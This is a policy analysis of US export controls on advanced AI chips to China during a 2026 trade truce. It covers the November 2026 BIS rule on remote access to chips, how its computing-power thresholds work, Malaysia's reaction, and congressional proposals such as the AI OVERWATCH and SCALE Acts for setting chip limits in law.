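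Former trade negotiator Wendy Cutler noted in February that Beijing reads the deal more broadly and objects to any new controls. In November, before BIS released its rule on remote access to AI chips, experts quoted by Ma urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. They argued that a truce is worth little if one side can suspend one control and issue another with a similar effect.

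That complaint is reasonable in some cases. If BIS had suspended the Affiliates Rule and then listed the same subsidiaries by name, it would have followed the wording of the deal while taking back most of what it had conceded. The argument is weaker for a control on a different subject, such as rented computing power. If the truce banned all new controls, the chip limits would also stay frozen for as long as the two governments kept renewing it, even if chips and the ways of obtaining them changed. The United States is unlikely to have accepted such a condition without asking China for a similar promise, and neither account contains one.

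China repeated its broader reading after BIS released the remote-access rule on November 16. A foreign ministry spokesperson said the new restrictions "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said they departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither ministry named a specific term that the rule had broken.

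China did not end the truce over the rule. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen that week, and on November 24 the commerce ministry extended its suspension of the mineral ban. Beijing may have decided that the truce mattered more than a quick response to one rule. It may also have preferred to wait, since its main suspensions all end in January and letting them expire would restore the controls.

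## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

For almost 18 years, BIS let companies rent out American computing power to customers who would have needed a license to buy the hardware. On November 16, 2026, it announced an interim final rule restricting this practice for Chinese customers. The rule took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It is the broadest tightening of the AI chip controls since January 2025, though it leaves the chip limits of October 2023 unchanged.

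### The 2009 position on cloud computing

In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that the EAR did not cover the sale of computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also took the view that a company could let people abroad use a program on its American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download the code.

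This was a natural reading of rules about moving goods, software and technology, because a customer who rents a chip over the internet never receives it. It became a problem in October 2022, when BIS began restricting chips based on their computing power, because customers can use that power almost as well from another country.

The controls then treated two very similar arrangements differently. After the 2023 revision, a seller needed a license to sell 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, but no one needed a license if a Malaysian company bought the same chips and rented them all to the Chinese company.

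Wiley concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" the 2009 position, but BIS has not fully abandoned it. BIS still does not treat the rental itself as an export. It does require a license to supply chips to a data center that will rent them to certain customers, or to use chips already there for that purpose.

### How the control works

A seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. A company counts as from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Indirect access also counts, such as when a data center rents to a middleman who serves a Chinese developer. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects sellers and data centers to investigate who owns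 their customers.

The new control depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data center can be in any foreign country. It appears to exclude data centers in the United States, because selling a chip to one of them is not an export. Johnson reported that the new restrictions apply to data centers in the embargoed countries, but BIS already required licenses for advanced chips going there.

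BIS set the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000. For Nvidia's H100, which has a TPP of 15,832, the conversion is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A data center could give Chinese customers remote access to 757 H100s, or about 574 of AMD's faster MI325X chips, and stay just under the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in most countries import more than twice as much computing power each year without a license.

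The threshold is also low compared with what developers need to train the largest models. A TPP of 12,000,000 equals 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second (12,000,000 ÷ 16). At that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take more than four years even if the chips never sat idle. A Chinese university could still rent enough chips for a good deal of research, but a company could not train a model of that size at one site in a useful amount of time unless someone got a license.

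BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two linked sites, the chips' combined TPP of about 15.8 million is over the threshold. If the sites are not linked, they are counted separately, and each is well below it.

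This way of counting is stricter on training than on running models. Sites that train one model together would need to be linked, but a company running a finished model can put a copy at each site and let each serve different users. The company might therefore rent just under the threshold from several unconnected operators, although BIS could argue that copying the same data to every site links the sites. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comments.

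The table applies the rule to some simplified cases, each involving 1,000 H100s unless it gives another number.

| Data center operator and customers | License needed for the chips? |
|---|---|
| German company in Germany, renting to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| The same company, renting only 500 H100s to that developer | No |
| The same company, renting to a Chinese retailer for product recommendations | No |
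| Malaysian company in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia, with no Chinese customers | No, but the seller must report to BIS |
| American company in Malaysia, renting to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |

The retailer benefits from an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which predict what a shopper might buy or which video a user might watch next. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same security threat as advanced AI models. That seems right, but the exemption will be hard to enforce. A customer could use the same H100s for recommendations during the day and to train a language model at night, and the operator may be unable to see which program is running.

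The control still applies after a chip reaches its destination. If a data center operator buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the operator needs a license for the new use, even if the chips never move and the operator had no part in the original export. BIS also removed the usual allowance for foreign products with only a small share of American parts, so a chip built into a foreign-made server is still controlled.

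The control covers only chips and computers classified under 3A090 and 4A090, which excludes chips below the 2023 limits, such as Nvidia's H20. A foreign data center could rent out thousands of H20s to Chinese companies without needing a license under this provision, even though the H20 is good at running large models. Because the new control depends on the 2023 limits, it will share their weaknesses until BIS revises them.

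Officials will review applications for remote access case by case, but for shipments to China they still presume denial if a chip is too powerful for the January 2026 policy on the H200. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting Nvidia's newest chips in Malaysia than of buying them for a data center in Shanghai. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is "further aligning" remote access with the controls on shipments, but the standards for reviewing applications still differ considerably.

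### Five countries with a higher risk of diversion

The license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is separate from the control on renting, and it applies even if no Chinese company will use the chips. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will go elsewhere. The requirement is meant to catch physical smuggling, which the renting control would miss.

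In October 2023, BIS extended licensing requirements to more than 40 other countries but did not list the five countries. The November rule also restores the published requirements for the countries listed in 2023 by removing most of the unenforced Diffusion Rule.

The five-country requirement exempts companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that the seller reports to BIS. This gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers has to wait while its supplier seeks a license, but an American competitor in Malaysia can take delivery immediately. BIS has a security reason for the distinction, since it can investigate and penalize an American parent company more easily.

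The Commerce Secretary can designate more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, so BIS can update this part of the controls without setting new technical limits. BIS also threatens import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. It is proposing to use import restrictions, a trade measure, to enforce a chip control, whereas in the trade truce the administration suspended an export control to obtain trade concessions.

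Malaysia has the most at stake of the five. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centers since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit for data centers and cloud computing. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, and that investors and lenders are reassessing the sector.

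The Malaysian government initially said data centers must comply with the rule. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, then asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of services for third parties. According to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026), Malaysia was also investigating alleged re-exports of chips.

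On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position. Malaysia accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia thus accepted the rule where it affects Malaysia least, since BIS exempted American firms from the five-country requirement. Anwar's objection does not change anyone's legal duties, because BIS places the requirement on whoever exports or transfers the chips. But American officials will find it much harder to trace chips or check a data center's customers without the Malaysian government's help.

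### Why the rule came in November

BIS had been considering remote access since October 2023, when it asked for comments on rented computing. By January 2026 it clearly regarded remote access as a security risk, since its H200 rule in the Federal Register required Chinese buyers to guard against unauthorized users. But for another ten months, a data center outside China could buy chips more powerful than the H200 and rent them to Chinese companies without any such condition.

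Several events in the autumn of 2026 made further delay harder to defend. News organizations were reporting on Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed and says some of the chips may have gone to China. A headline in The Information refers to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China involving a businesswoman associated with Megaspeed. These figures measure different things, and neither shows how many chips physically entered China.

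BIS announced the rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, following reports that included details of his ties to the same businesswoman. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal.

The scandal can explain the release date much better than the rule itself, which runs to 132 pages, changes ten parts of the EAR, and could not have been drafted in four days. Before the release, two people familiar with the process had described the rule as nearly finished, according to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The same article suggests that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. As head of the department, Lutnick had an obvious interest in showing that it was acting on diversion.

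Congress was another source of pressure. Republicans had lost the midterm elections at the start of the month, so the administration could expect more hostile questions from January. Morrison Foerster mentions predictions of "intense congressional oversight" of the administration's approach to diversion. Some Republicans also wanted action. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs this House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule as "an important step" on the day of its release.

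The most unusual feature of the announcement is that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

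BIS normally has no reason to tell the public that someone else wrote one of its rules. It may have wanted to show that the rule had higher-level support, or to distance itself from a text it disliked. The press release fits either explanation. It also suggests that the decision to publish came from outside BIS, and that factors besides a shortage of BIS staff could hold back an update.

The Treasury Department helped write the rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the main negotiators with China, so export control officials are unlikely to have surprised the trade negotiators with it. Treasury presumably judged that the truce would survive.

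The timing may have made that judgment easier. China had announced most of its extensions on November 9, a week before BIS released the rule. If BIS had published the rule in October, Beijing could have responded by refusing to extend the truce. By mid-November, it would have had to reverse extensions it had just announced, except for the suspension of its mineral export ban, which it had not yet renewed. No public evidence shows that officials timed the release for this reason.

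### China's response and the Shenzhen meeting

Two Chinese ministries condemned the rule on November 17. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua. "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for applying American law to business outside the United States. The commerce ministry complained that the rule interferes with trade between Chinese and foreign companies, Global Times reports.

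China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but named no product, company or date. The rule took effect as planned two days later, so Beijing could have said that Washington had persisted. In December 2024, by contrast, China banned mineral exports to the United States within a day of a new package of US chip controls.

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of 2026 on November 19, talking for about an hour on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm public remarks on both sides. Xi spoke of managing differences. Trump praised the work of the new Board of Trade, which the two governments had set up after the May summit, and wanted China to buy more from American farmers. The dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

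Farm trade was an easier subject than chip controls, which offered neither leader a similarly quick success. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that both sides might want to start with something relatively simple to show results and build trust. An agreement on crops would also help Trump in farming states after the midterm losses.

In 2023, BIS tightened the chip controls four weeks before a Biden–Xi summit, and the summit still went ahead. In 2026 the gap was only three days and a trade truce was also at risk, so the Shenzhen meeting is stronger evidence that the US can tighten the controls shortly before a summit without China canceling it. But Beijing had reasons to go ahead that would not apply to every summit. Xi was hosting leaders from across the region and wanted to present China as a defender of open trade, and canceling the meeting with Trump would have overshadowed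 the event.

China does not appear to have announced any countermeasure against the rule by early December. Its November 24 extension of the mineral suspension is a better sign of restraint than the friendly remarks in Shenzhen, because China could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse.

### Deadlines after the truce

Data centers that were providing significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license to continue. The exemption for recommender systems may spare some of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that those that miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat would be serious for an operator that needs new American chips every year, even if it already owns the chips it rents out.

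The rule's treatment of earlier deployments is probably the part most open to legal dispute. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's statements about their legal status "contestable". Companies signed contracts for those deployments while BIS's published position was that renting out computing power was not an export. They could reasonably have relied on that position, but the rule now requires them to seek permission for services they had thought lawful.

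Goods already on their way when the rule took effect can qualify for a 30-day grace period under certain conditions. Other new sales get no general delay, although some press accounts applied the 90 days to them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| December 2026 | Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |
| January 10, 2027 | Most of the trade truce ends unless the governments extend it |
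| January 19, 2027 | Public comments on the rule are due |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers need licenses to continue existing services |

The two governments will therefore have to decide on the truce before BIS receives all the comments and before the 90-day deadline. If BIS softens the rule in the new year, for example by raising the threshold or postponing the deadline, outsiders will struggle to tell whether it was responding to data center operators or to Beijing. A company with Chinese customers must also prepare an application without knowing whether the terms will last.

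BIS does not appear to have amended the rule or announced any license decisions under it by early December. The agency does not normally publish individual decisions, so it may have made some without announcing them. Operators may not learn how strict BIS will be until they receive decisions on their own applications.

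## Proposals to fix the thresholds or the timetable in law

BIS could withdraw the remote-access rule or the chip limits as quickly as it issued them, because Congress has left both the numbers and the timing to the executive branch. Since 2025, members of both parties have tried to write some of these decisions into law. They have come closest with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense bill, whose negotiated text would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for 18 months. Only one of the main proposals would make the Commerce Department reset its chip limits every year. That bill has no cosponsors and is not among the chip measures that lawmakers attached to the defense bill.

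### The two defense bills

Congress has passed a defense act every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers attach measures to it that might not pass alone. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried this in 2025 with the GAIN AI Act, which the Democrat Elizabeth Warren cosponsored. According to Mondaq, a chipmaker seeking an export license would have had to certify that it was prioritizing American customers. The Senate included the measure in its fiscal 2026 defense bill, which it passed 77 to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025).

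The final act left out the measure. Nvidia had lobbied against it with White House support, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the administration later put the measure's core principles into the January 2026 rule on the H200. That is largely true, since exporters must now certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. But BIS can drop this condition by issuing another rule, which it could not do if the condition were in a statute.

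Lawmakers attached the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the defense bill for fiscal 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version of the defense bill to the full Senate in June 2026, and the House passed its own on July 22. By then, Senate leaders had agreed to add the three chip bills to the Senate version, but it stalled until after the November elections. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed on December 3. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8.

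A senior House Republican released the text the same day, and the House could vote within the week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The three measures would become law only if both chambers passed the text and the president signed it.

### Freezing the limits

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed the SAFE Chips Act on December 4, 2025, with two more senators from each party. The bill would stop the executive from loosening controls on AI chips for 30 months. During that time, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licenses to sell China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any AI chip more powerful than those they could already get. After that, the department would have to brief Congress a month before changing the rules, according to The Jerusalem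 Post.

*Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), from Senator Pete Ricketts' office, presented the bill as writing the Trump administration's own limits into law. Four days later, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which the bill would have prevented. The Senate referred the bill to the Banking Committee, and Digital Policy Alert's *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025* lists no action after its introduction.

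The bill would have stopped BIS from loosening the limits but would not have required it to tighten them. BIS could have complied by leaving the limits unchanged for 30 months while manufacturers designed new chips to fit within them.

### A say for Congress over each sale

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, and his committee approved it on January 21, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) compares its procedure to congressional oversight of arms sales. The House version also included a ban on Blackwell sales for at least two years. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, supported the bill but would have preferred to ban the H200 outright, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

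Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026) reports that David Sacks opposed the bill and that opponents repeated the administration's case for selling to China.

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would create two groups of data-center chips and set numerical thresholds for both in statute. Banks introduced this Senate version in April with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The lower group, "covered" chips, includes any chip that has a TPP of 4,800 or more, falls in the 2023 gray zone, or reads its memory at 1,400 gigabytes per second or faster. The memory-speed test would cover Nvidia's H20, which falls outside the published limits.

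The upper group, "restricted" chips, starts at a TPP of 21,000, the ceiling in the January rule. It also includes any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, if its scores reach the 2023 figures. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, an older product, but a new chip with the same speed would count as restricted. This date test would tighten the control without any change to the numbers, because Chinese buyers would have fewer legal options each year as manufacturers stopped making the older models.

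Before approving a license for a covered chip, BIS would have to send the application to two congressional committees and wait 30 days. It would also have to certify, among other things, that the buyer does not support the Chinese military and that the sale will not reduce supplies for Americans. Faisal describes the 30 days as a window in which Congress could block the license. If the procedure follows the one for arms sales, the president could veto a resolution blocking the sale, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The reporting requirement might matter more, since BIS would have to explain individual sales that it now approves in private.

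Under the Senate text as introduced, BIS could not change the thresholds until two years after the administration sent Congress a national AI strategy, though it could presumably still impose stricter limits under its general powers in the meantime. To change the thresholds, BIS would also have to consult the two committees, update the strategy and win a majority vote on an interagency panel. The text does not require BIS to make any changes.

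By July, the version in the Senate defense bill had an 18-month ban on the most advanced chips, and the December text keeps that length. If the ban starts when Trump signs the bill and he signs in late December, it will end around June 2028, during a presidential campaign.

### Tracking chips and reaching rented ones

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version, which would require advanced chips to have a way of showing their location. Exporters would have to tell the government if a chip left its intended destination or someone tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Faisal describes the defense-bill version as requiring companies to use either location tracking or inventory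 monitoring.

The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, asked congressional leaders in September to leave the measure out. It argued that foreign customers would stop trusting American products. That is a real commercial risk, especially since China has already accused Nvidia of building back doors into the H20. Even so, Nvidia announced on November 30 that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software, and Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that week that smugglers were getting Nvidia chips into China. A legal requirement would also apply to Nvidia's competitors.

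Lawmakers have also tried to extend export controls to chips rented over a network. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate proposal, would give BIS explicit authority to control remote access to chips, as it controls shipments. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill goes further by requiring the Commerce Department to impose a license requirement for remote access. Because BIS already issued such a requirement in November, the mandate would mainly prevent a later administration from abandoning it as part of a trade deal. Explicit authority would also help BIS against companies that dispute its power over existing data centers.

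### A deadline for the allies

The MATCH Act would set a deadline for allies to adopt controls on chip-making tools. The Commerce and State Departments would first ask allied governments to restrict the same tools as the United States. If an ally did not, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's toolmakers. Ricketts introduced the Senate version with Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim and Republican Jim Risch. The House version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dates from April 2026.

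Allies would have 150 days, about five months, to match the American controls, according to Faisal. The Dutch government took between four and eleven months to follow each earlier round, so this would be quick, but within the range of past responses. Negotiators also softened the rules on servicing. The earlier text would have banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, while the new text would let it do so with American permission. McGuire said the bill would still block exports of several important tools that contain American technology and that China can now buy.

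The Dutch government opposes the bill on ASML's behalf, and American industry groups say it would damage diplomacy. The bill would reduce the gap after one American update, but it would not require the allies to follow the next one within 150 days.

### Which measures would recur

| Measure | Effect on timing | Recurring review of limits? | Status on December 8, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Adds a condition to licenses | No | Not in the final fiscal 2026 act; BIS adopted similar conditions by rule |
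| SAFE Chips Act | Bars loosening for 30 months | No | In a Senate committee |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | 18-month ban; 30-day notice for other sales | No, though Congress would see each license | In the negotiated fiscal 2027 text |
| Chip Security Act | Adds a duty to track chips | No | In the negotiated fiscal 2027 text |
| Remote-access requirement | Orders one license requirement | No | In the negotiated fiscal 2027 text |
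| MATCH Act | Sets one deadline for allies | No | In the negotiated fiscal 2027 text, softened |
| SCALE Act | Requires a new limit every year | Yes | In House committees, with no cosponsors |

A ban with an expiry date forces a decision, as the yearly licenses for Samsung and SK Hynix do. But it forces only one decision, and Congress could extend the ban without reviewing the thresholds.

### The rolling technical threshold

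The SCALE Act grew out of the argument over Nvidia's H20. In July 2025, Lutnick defended sales of the chip by calling it only Nvidia's "fourth best", The Hill reported. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, replied that the test should instead be whether the H20 was better than anything China could make. He asked for a "floating technical benchmark" just above current Chinese capability, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025).

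The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) set out the idea more fully in a letter that August, calling it a "rolling technical threshold". Under it, American companies could sell China chips slightly better than the best chip Chinese firms produce at commercial scale. BIS would set the threshold from a yearly intelligence assessment, using TPP, performance density, the speed of links between chips, and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar also wanted to hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's. He warned that China could otherwise catch up by buying large numbers of weaker chips.

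The theory is that Chinese developers would keep buying American chips, which would always be slightly better than Huawei's best chip and have more mature software, so Huawei would struggle to sell its own. The developers would gain little computing power beyond what they could have had anyway. The theory depends on Beijing letting its companies buy the American chips, which it has often refused to do.

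Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act on April 15, 2026, without cosponsors. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after its introduction. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026) gives this timetable:

- Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence publish measures of the AI hardware that China and other "countries of concern" have.
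- Within another 90 days, they report to Congress on how much such hardware those countries make, import and rent.
- Within a year of enactment, and at least annually after that, the secretary sets an upper limit for exports. Officials must refuse licenses for anything above it.

The limit for a single chip could not exceed 110 percent of the performance of China's best qualifying chip. To qualify, a chip would have to be in sustained production at a volume that could meet at least a quarter of demand from the countries of concern. If none qualified, officials would have to refuse every application. The secretary could lower the limit from one year to the next only by citing a specific security threat.

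The bill also sets a cap on total computing power that is half the figure in Moolenaar's letter. Officials would apply a presumption of denial to any sale that would raise the computing power in the countries of concern, or accessible to their companies elsewhere, above 5 percent of the American total.

### Three limits over three years

A simple example shows how a rolling threshold differs from a fixed limit and from one that follows the American frontier, as Lutnick's "fourth best" standard would. The figures are TPP scores, and the assumptions are illustrative:

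- The best American chip scores 36,000 in year 1 and improves by 50 percent a year.
- China's best mass-produced chip scores 10,000 in year 1 and gains 2,000 a year.
- The fixed limit stays at 21,000, the ceiling in the January 2026 rule.
- The rolling limit is 110 percent of the Chinese chip's score.
- The lagged limit equals the score of the best American chip from two years earlier.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
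|---|---|---|---|
| Best American chip | 36,000 | 54,000 | 81,000 |
| Best mass-produced Chinese chip | 10,000 | 12,000 | 14,000 |
| Fixed limit | 21,000 | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Rolling limit | 11,000 | 13,200 | 15,400 |
| Lagged limit | 16,000 | 24,000 | 36,000 |

By year 3, the lagged limit would let China buy chips more than two and a half times as fast as its own, and the fixed limit would let it buy chips one and a half times as fast. The rolling limit would only allow chips a tenth faster than China's own in every year. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would be within the fixed and lagged limits in all three years but would exceed the rolling limit each year, though only narrowly in year 3.

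The order of the three limits depends on how fast Chinese chips improve. If the Chinese chip doubled in speed each year, it would have a TPP of 40,000 in year 3, and the rolling limit would be the loosest of the three at 44,000. The fixed limit would then stop Nvidia from selling China a chip with a TPP of 30,000, even though China was mass-producing a faster one. A rolling limit would allow that sale, but it would also loosen American export policy fastest when China was catching up fastest. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the chips China can buy still add much to what it can make.

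A rolling limit would normally rise, so BIS could announce the annual date without encouraging stockpiling. The first year would be an exception, because in this example the first rolling limit would be well below the current ceiling, and Chinese companies would have up to a year to buy H200s before it took effect.

### Who would measure what

BIS can apply a fixed limit using the manufacturer's data sheet. A company can design a chip that scores 20,999 to stay just under the limit, but anyone can check the calculation.

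A lagged limit would also need a record of which American chip was best on a given date. The data would be public, but American companies could influence it. Nvidia could raise a later year's limit by selling a few units of a very fast, expensive chip today. A ranking would be even easier to change, since three minor variants of the newest product would push the next-best model to fourth place.

A rolling limit would require the government to measure Chinese products and factories, which is much harder. Even the origin of Huawei's best chip is in dispute. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2025) quotes a letter in which Moolenaar wrote that Huawei's flagship had apparently come from Taiwan and South Korea. The bill defines indigenous production as chips that Chinese or other listed entities design and that factories in China fabricate, so inspectors might have to take a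 processor apart to decide whether it counts. The bill does not explain how to treat a processor that contains Chinese logic and Korean memory.

Officials would then have to estimate production and demand. Moolenaar's letter cites a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Even if these were all one model, they would have met the 25 percent test only if total demand were 800,000 chips or fewer. Spreading the same output over several models would make the test harder to pass. Huawei could therefore keep American competitors out by offering more variants or hiding how many chips it makes. Chinese AI developers would want American chips let in, and could exaggerate domestic output to raise the limit.

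American companies would also benefit from high estimates. Nvidia, for example, would sell more if the government believed Huawei was advancing quickly. Outsiders could not fully check the result, because the secretary could put some of the evidence in a classified annex.

The bill also leaves open which chip is "most capable" if one Chinese product is faster and another has better memory bandwidth. The 5 percent cap would be hard to calculate for cloud services. If a Chinese company can rent any of 100,000 chips in Malaysia but uses 1,000, either number could count as "accessible" under the definition. H20s would not count toward the cap unless the secretary added them, because the bill's definition starts with chips above the 2023 limits. The cap could therefore allow the build-up of weaker chips that Moolenaar warned about.

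### Should Congress write the limits?

Congress corrects laws slowly, and technical definitions in a statute can stay in force after they stop being useful. The 1997 computer export act, with its waiting period and outdated measure of speed, is an example. The SCALE Act already needs a correction, because it twice refers to thresholds in subsection (d) that are in subsection (c). A regulator can fix such a mistake with a short notice, but Congress has to pass another bill.

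Supporters can answer that the SCALE Act fixes a date and a formula and leaves the numbers to the executive. This is better than writing a threshold of 4,800 or 21,000 into law, but the secretary could not change the measures until two years after the first assessment. Nvidia was selling a redesigned chip a month after BIS issued its first limits, so a company could exploit a weakness in the measures for most of those two years. Officials could still refuse the licenses, because the bill never obliges them to approve a sale. Outdated measures would therefore harm predictability more than security.

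After the two years, either of two congressional committees could stop the secretary from changing or removing a measure by objecting in writing. A court might well strike that provision down, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot override executive decisions without passing legislation and presenting it to the president.

The bill's annual review is also weaker than it looks, because it requires a new limit every year but a new assessment only after each "update" to the measures. If "update" means a change in what officials measure, the first two or three limits could be based on the same data. A short amendment requiring fresh data each year would solve this.

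The other main objection is that fixing chip controls in law would limit the president's ability to bargain with China by offering to loosen them or threatening to tighten them in a dispute over rare earths. During the committee debate in January, Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, wanted lawmakers to revise the AI OVERWATCH Act in consultation with the administration. Warren argued in September that Congress should set the policy because it should not be decided in talks with China that included technology executives.

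Export controls would remain part of the dispute even if Congress wrote them into statute. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese embassy condemned the three bills in July, before either chamber had voted on them as law. But a statute would change what negotiators could promise. A president could truthfully tell Beijing that only Congress can lift the Blackwell ban, so China would have less reason to demand an end to the ban in return for minerals. He could still bargain over the H200, because the AI OVERWATCH Act leaves those licenses to the executive once it has notified Congress.

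## Does trade escalation make updates harder to issue?

Since 2022, trade conflict has shortened the duration of US chip controls more than it has stopped the government from issuing them. The truce after the tariff war seems to have held back more measures than the tariff war did. The table lists the main measures and the state of trade relations when each came out.

| Date | Direction | Instrument | US–China trade relations | Chinese response | In force a year later? |
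|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tightening | First chip and tool rule | Older tariffs, no truce at stake | Curbs on Micron, gallium and germanium in 2023 | Yes |
| October 2023 | Tightening | Revised chip and tool rules | Thaw before a summit | Graphite permits | Yes |
| December 2024 | Tightening | Memory and tool rule, 140 listings | Older tariffs, new president elected | Ban on some minerals for the US | Yes |
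| January 2025 | Tightening | Foundry rule and AI Diffusion Rule | The same | No new mineral controls that month | Foundry rule yes; Diffusion Rule on the books but unenforced |
| April 2025 | Tightening | Letter on Nvidia's H20 | Tariff war | None separate from its response to tariffs | No, reversed in July |
| May 2025 | Tightening | Letters on chip-design software | Tariff pause, dispute over magnets | Faster rare-earth licenses after talks | No, withdrawn after about 40 days |
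| August 2025 | Loosening | Licenses for the H20 | Talks | Officials discouraged purchases | Unclear; sales soon dwindled |
| September 2025 | Tightening | Affiliates Rule | Talks | Broad rare-earth controls | No, suspended after 42 days |
| November 2025 | Loosening | Suspension of the Affiliates Rule | Truce | Suspended its October controls | Yes, extended to January 2027 |
| January 2026 | Loosening | Rule on the H200 | Truce | Limited imports | Too early to say |
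| April 2026 | Tightening | Letters on Hua Hong | Truce, weeks before a summit | None known | Too early to say |
| November 2026 | Tightening | Remote-access rule | Truce, three days before a summit | Protest and an unspecific threat | Too early to say |

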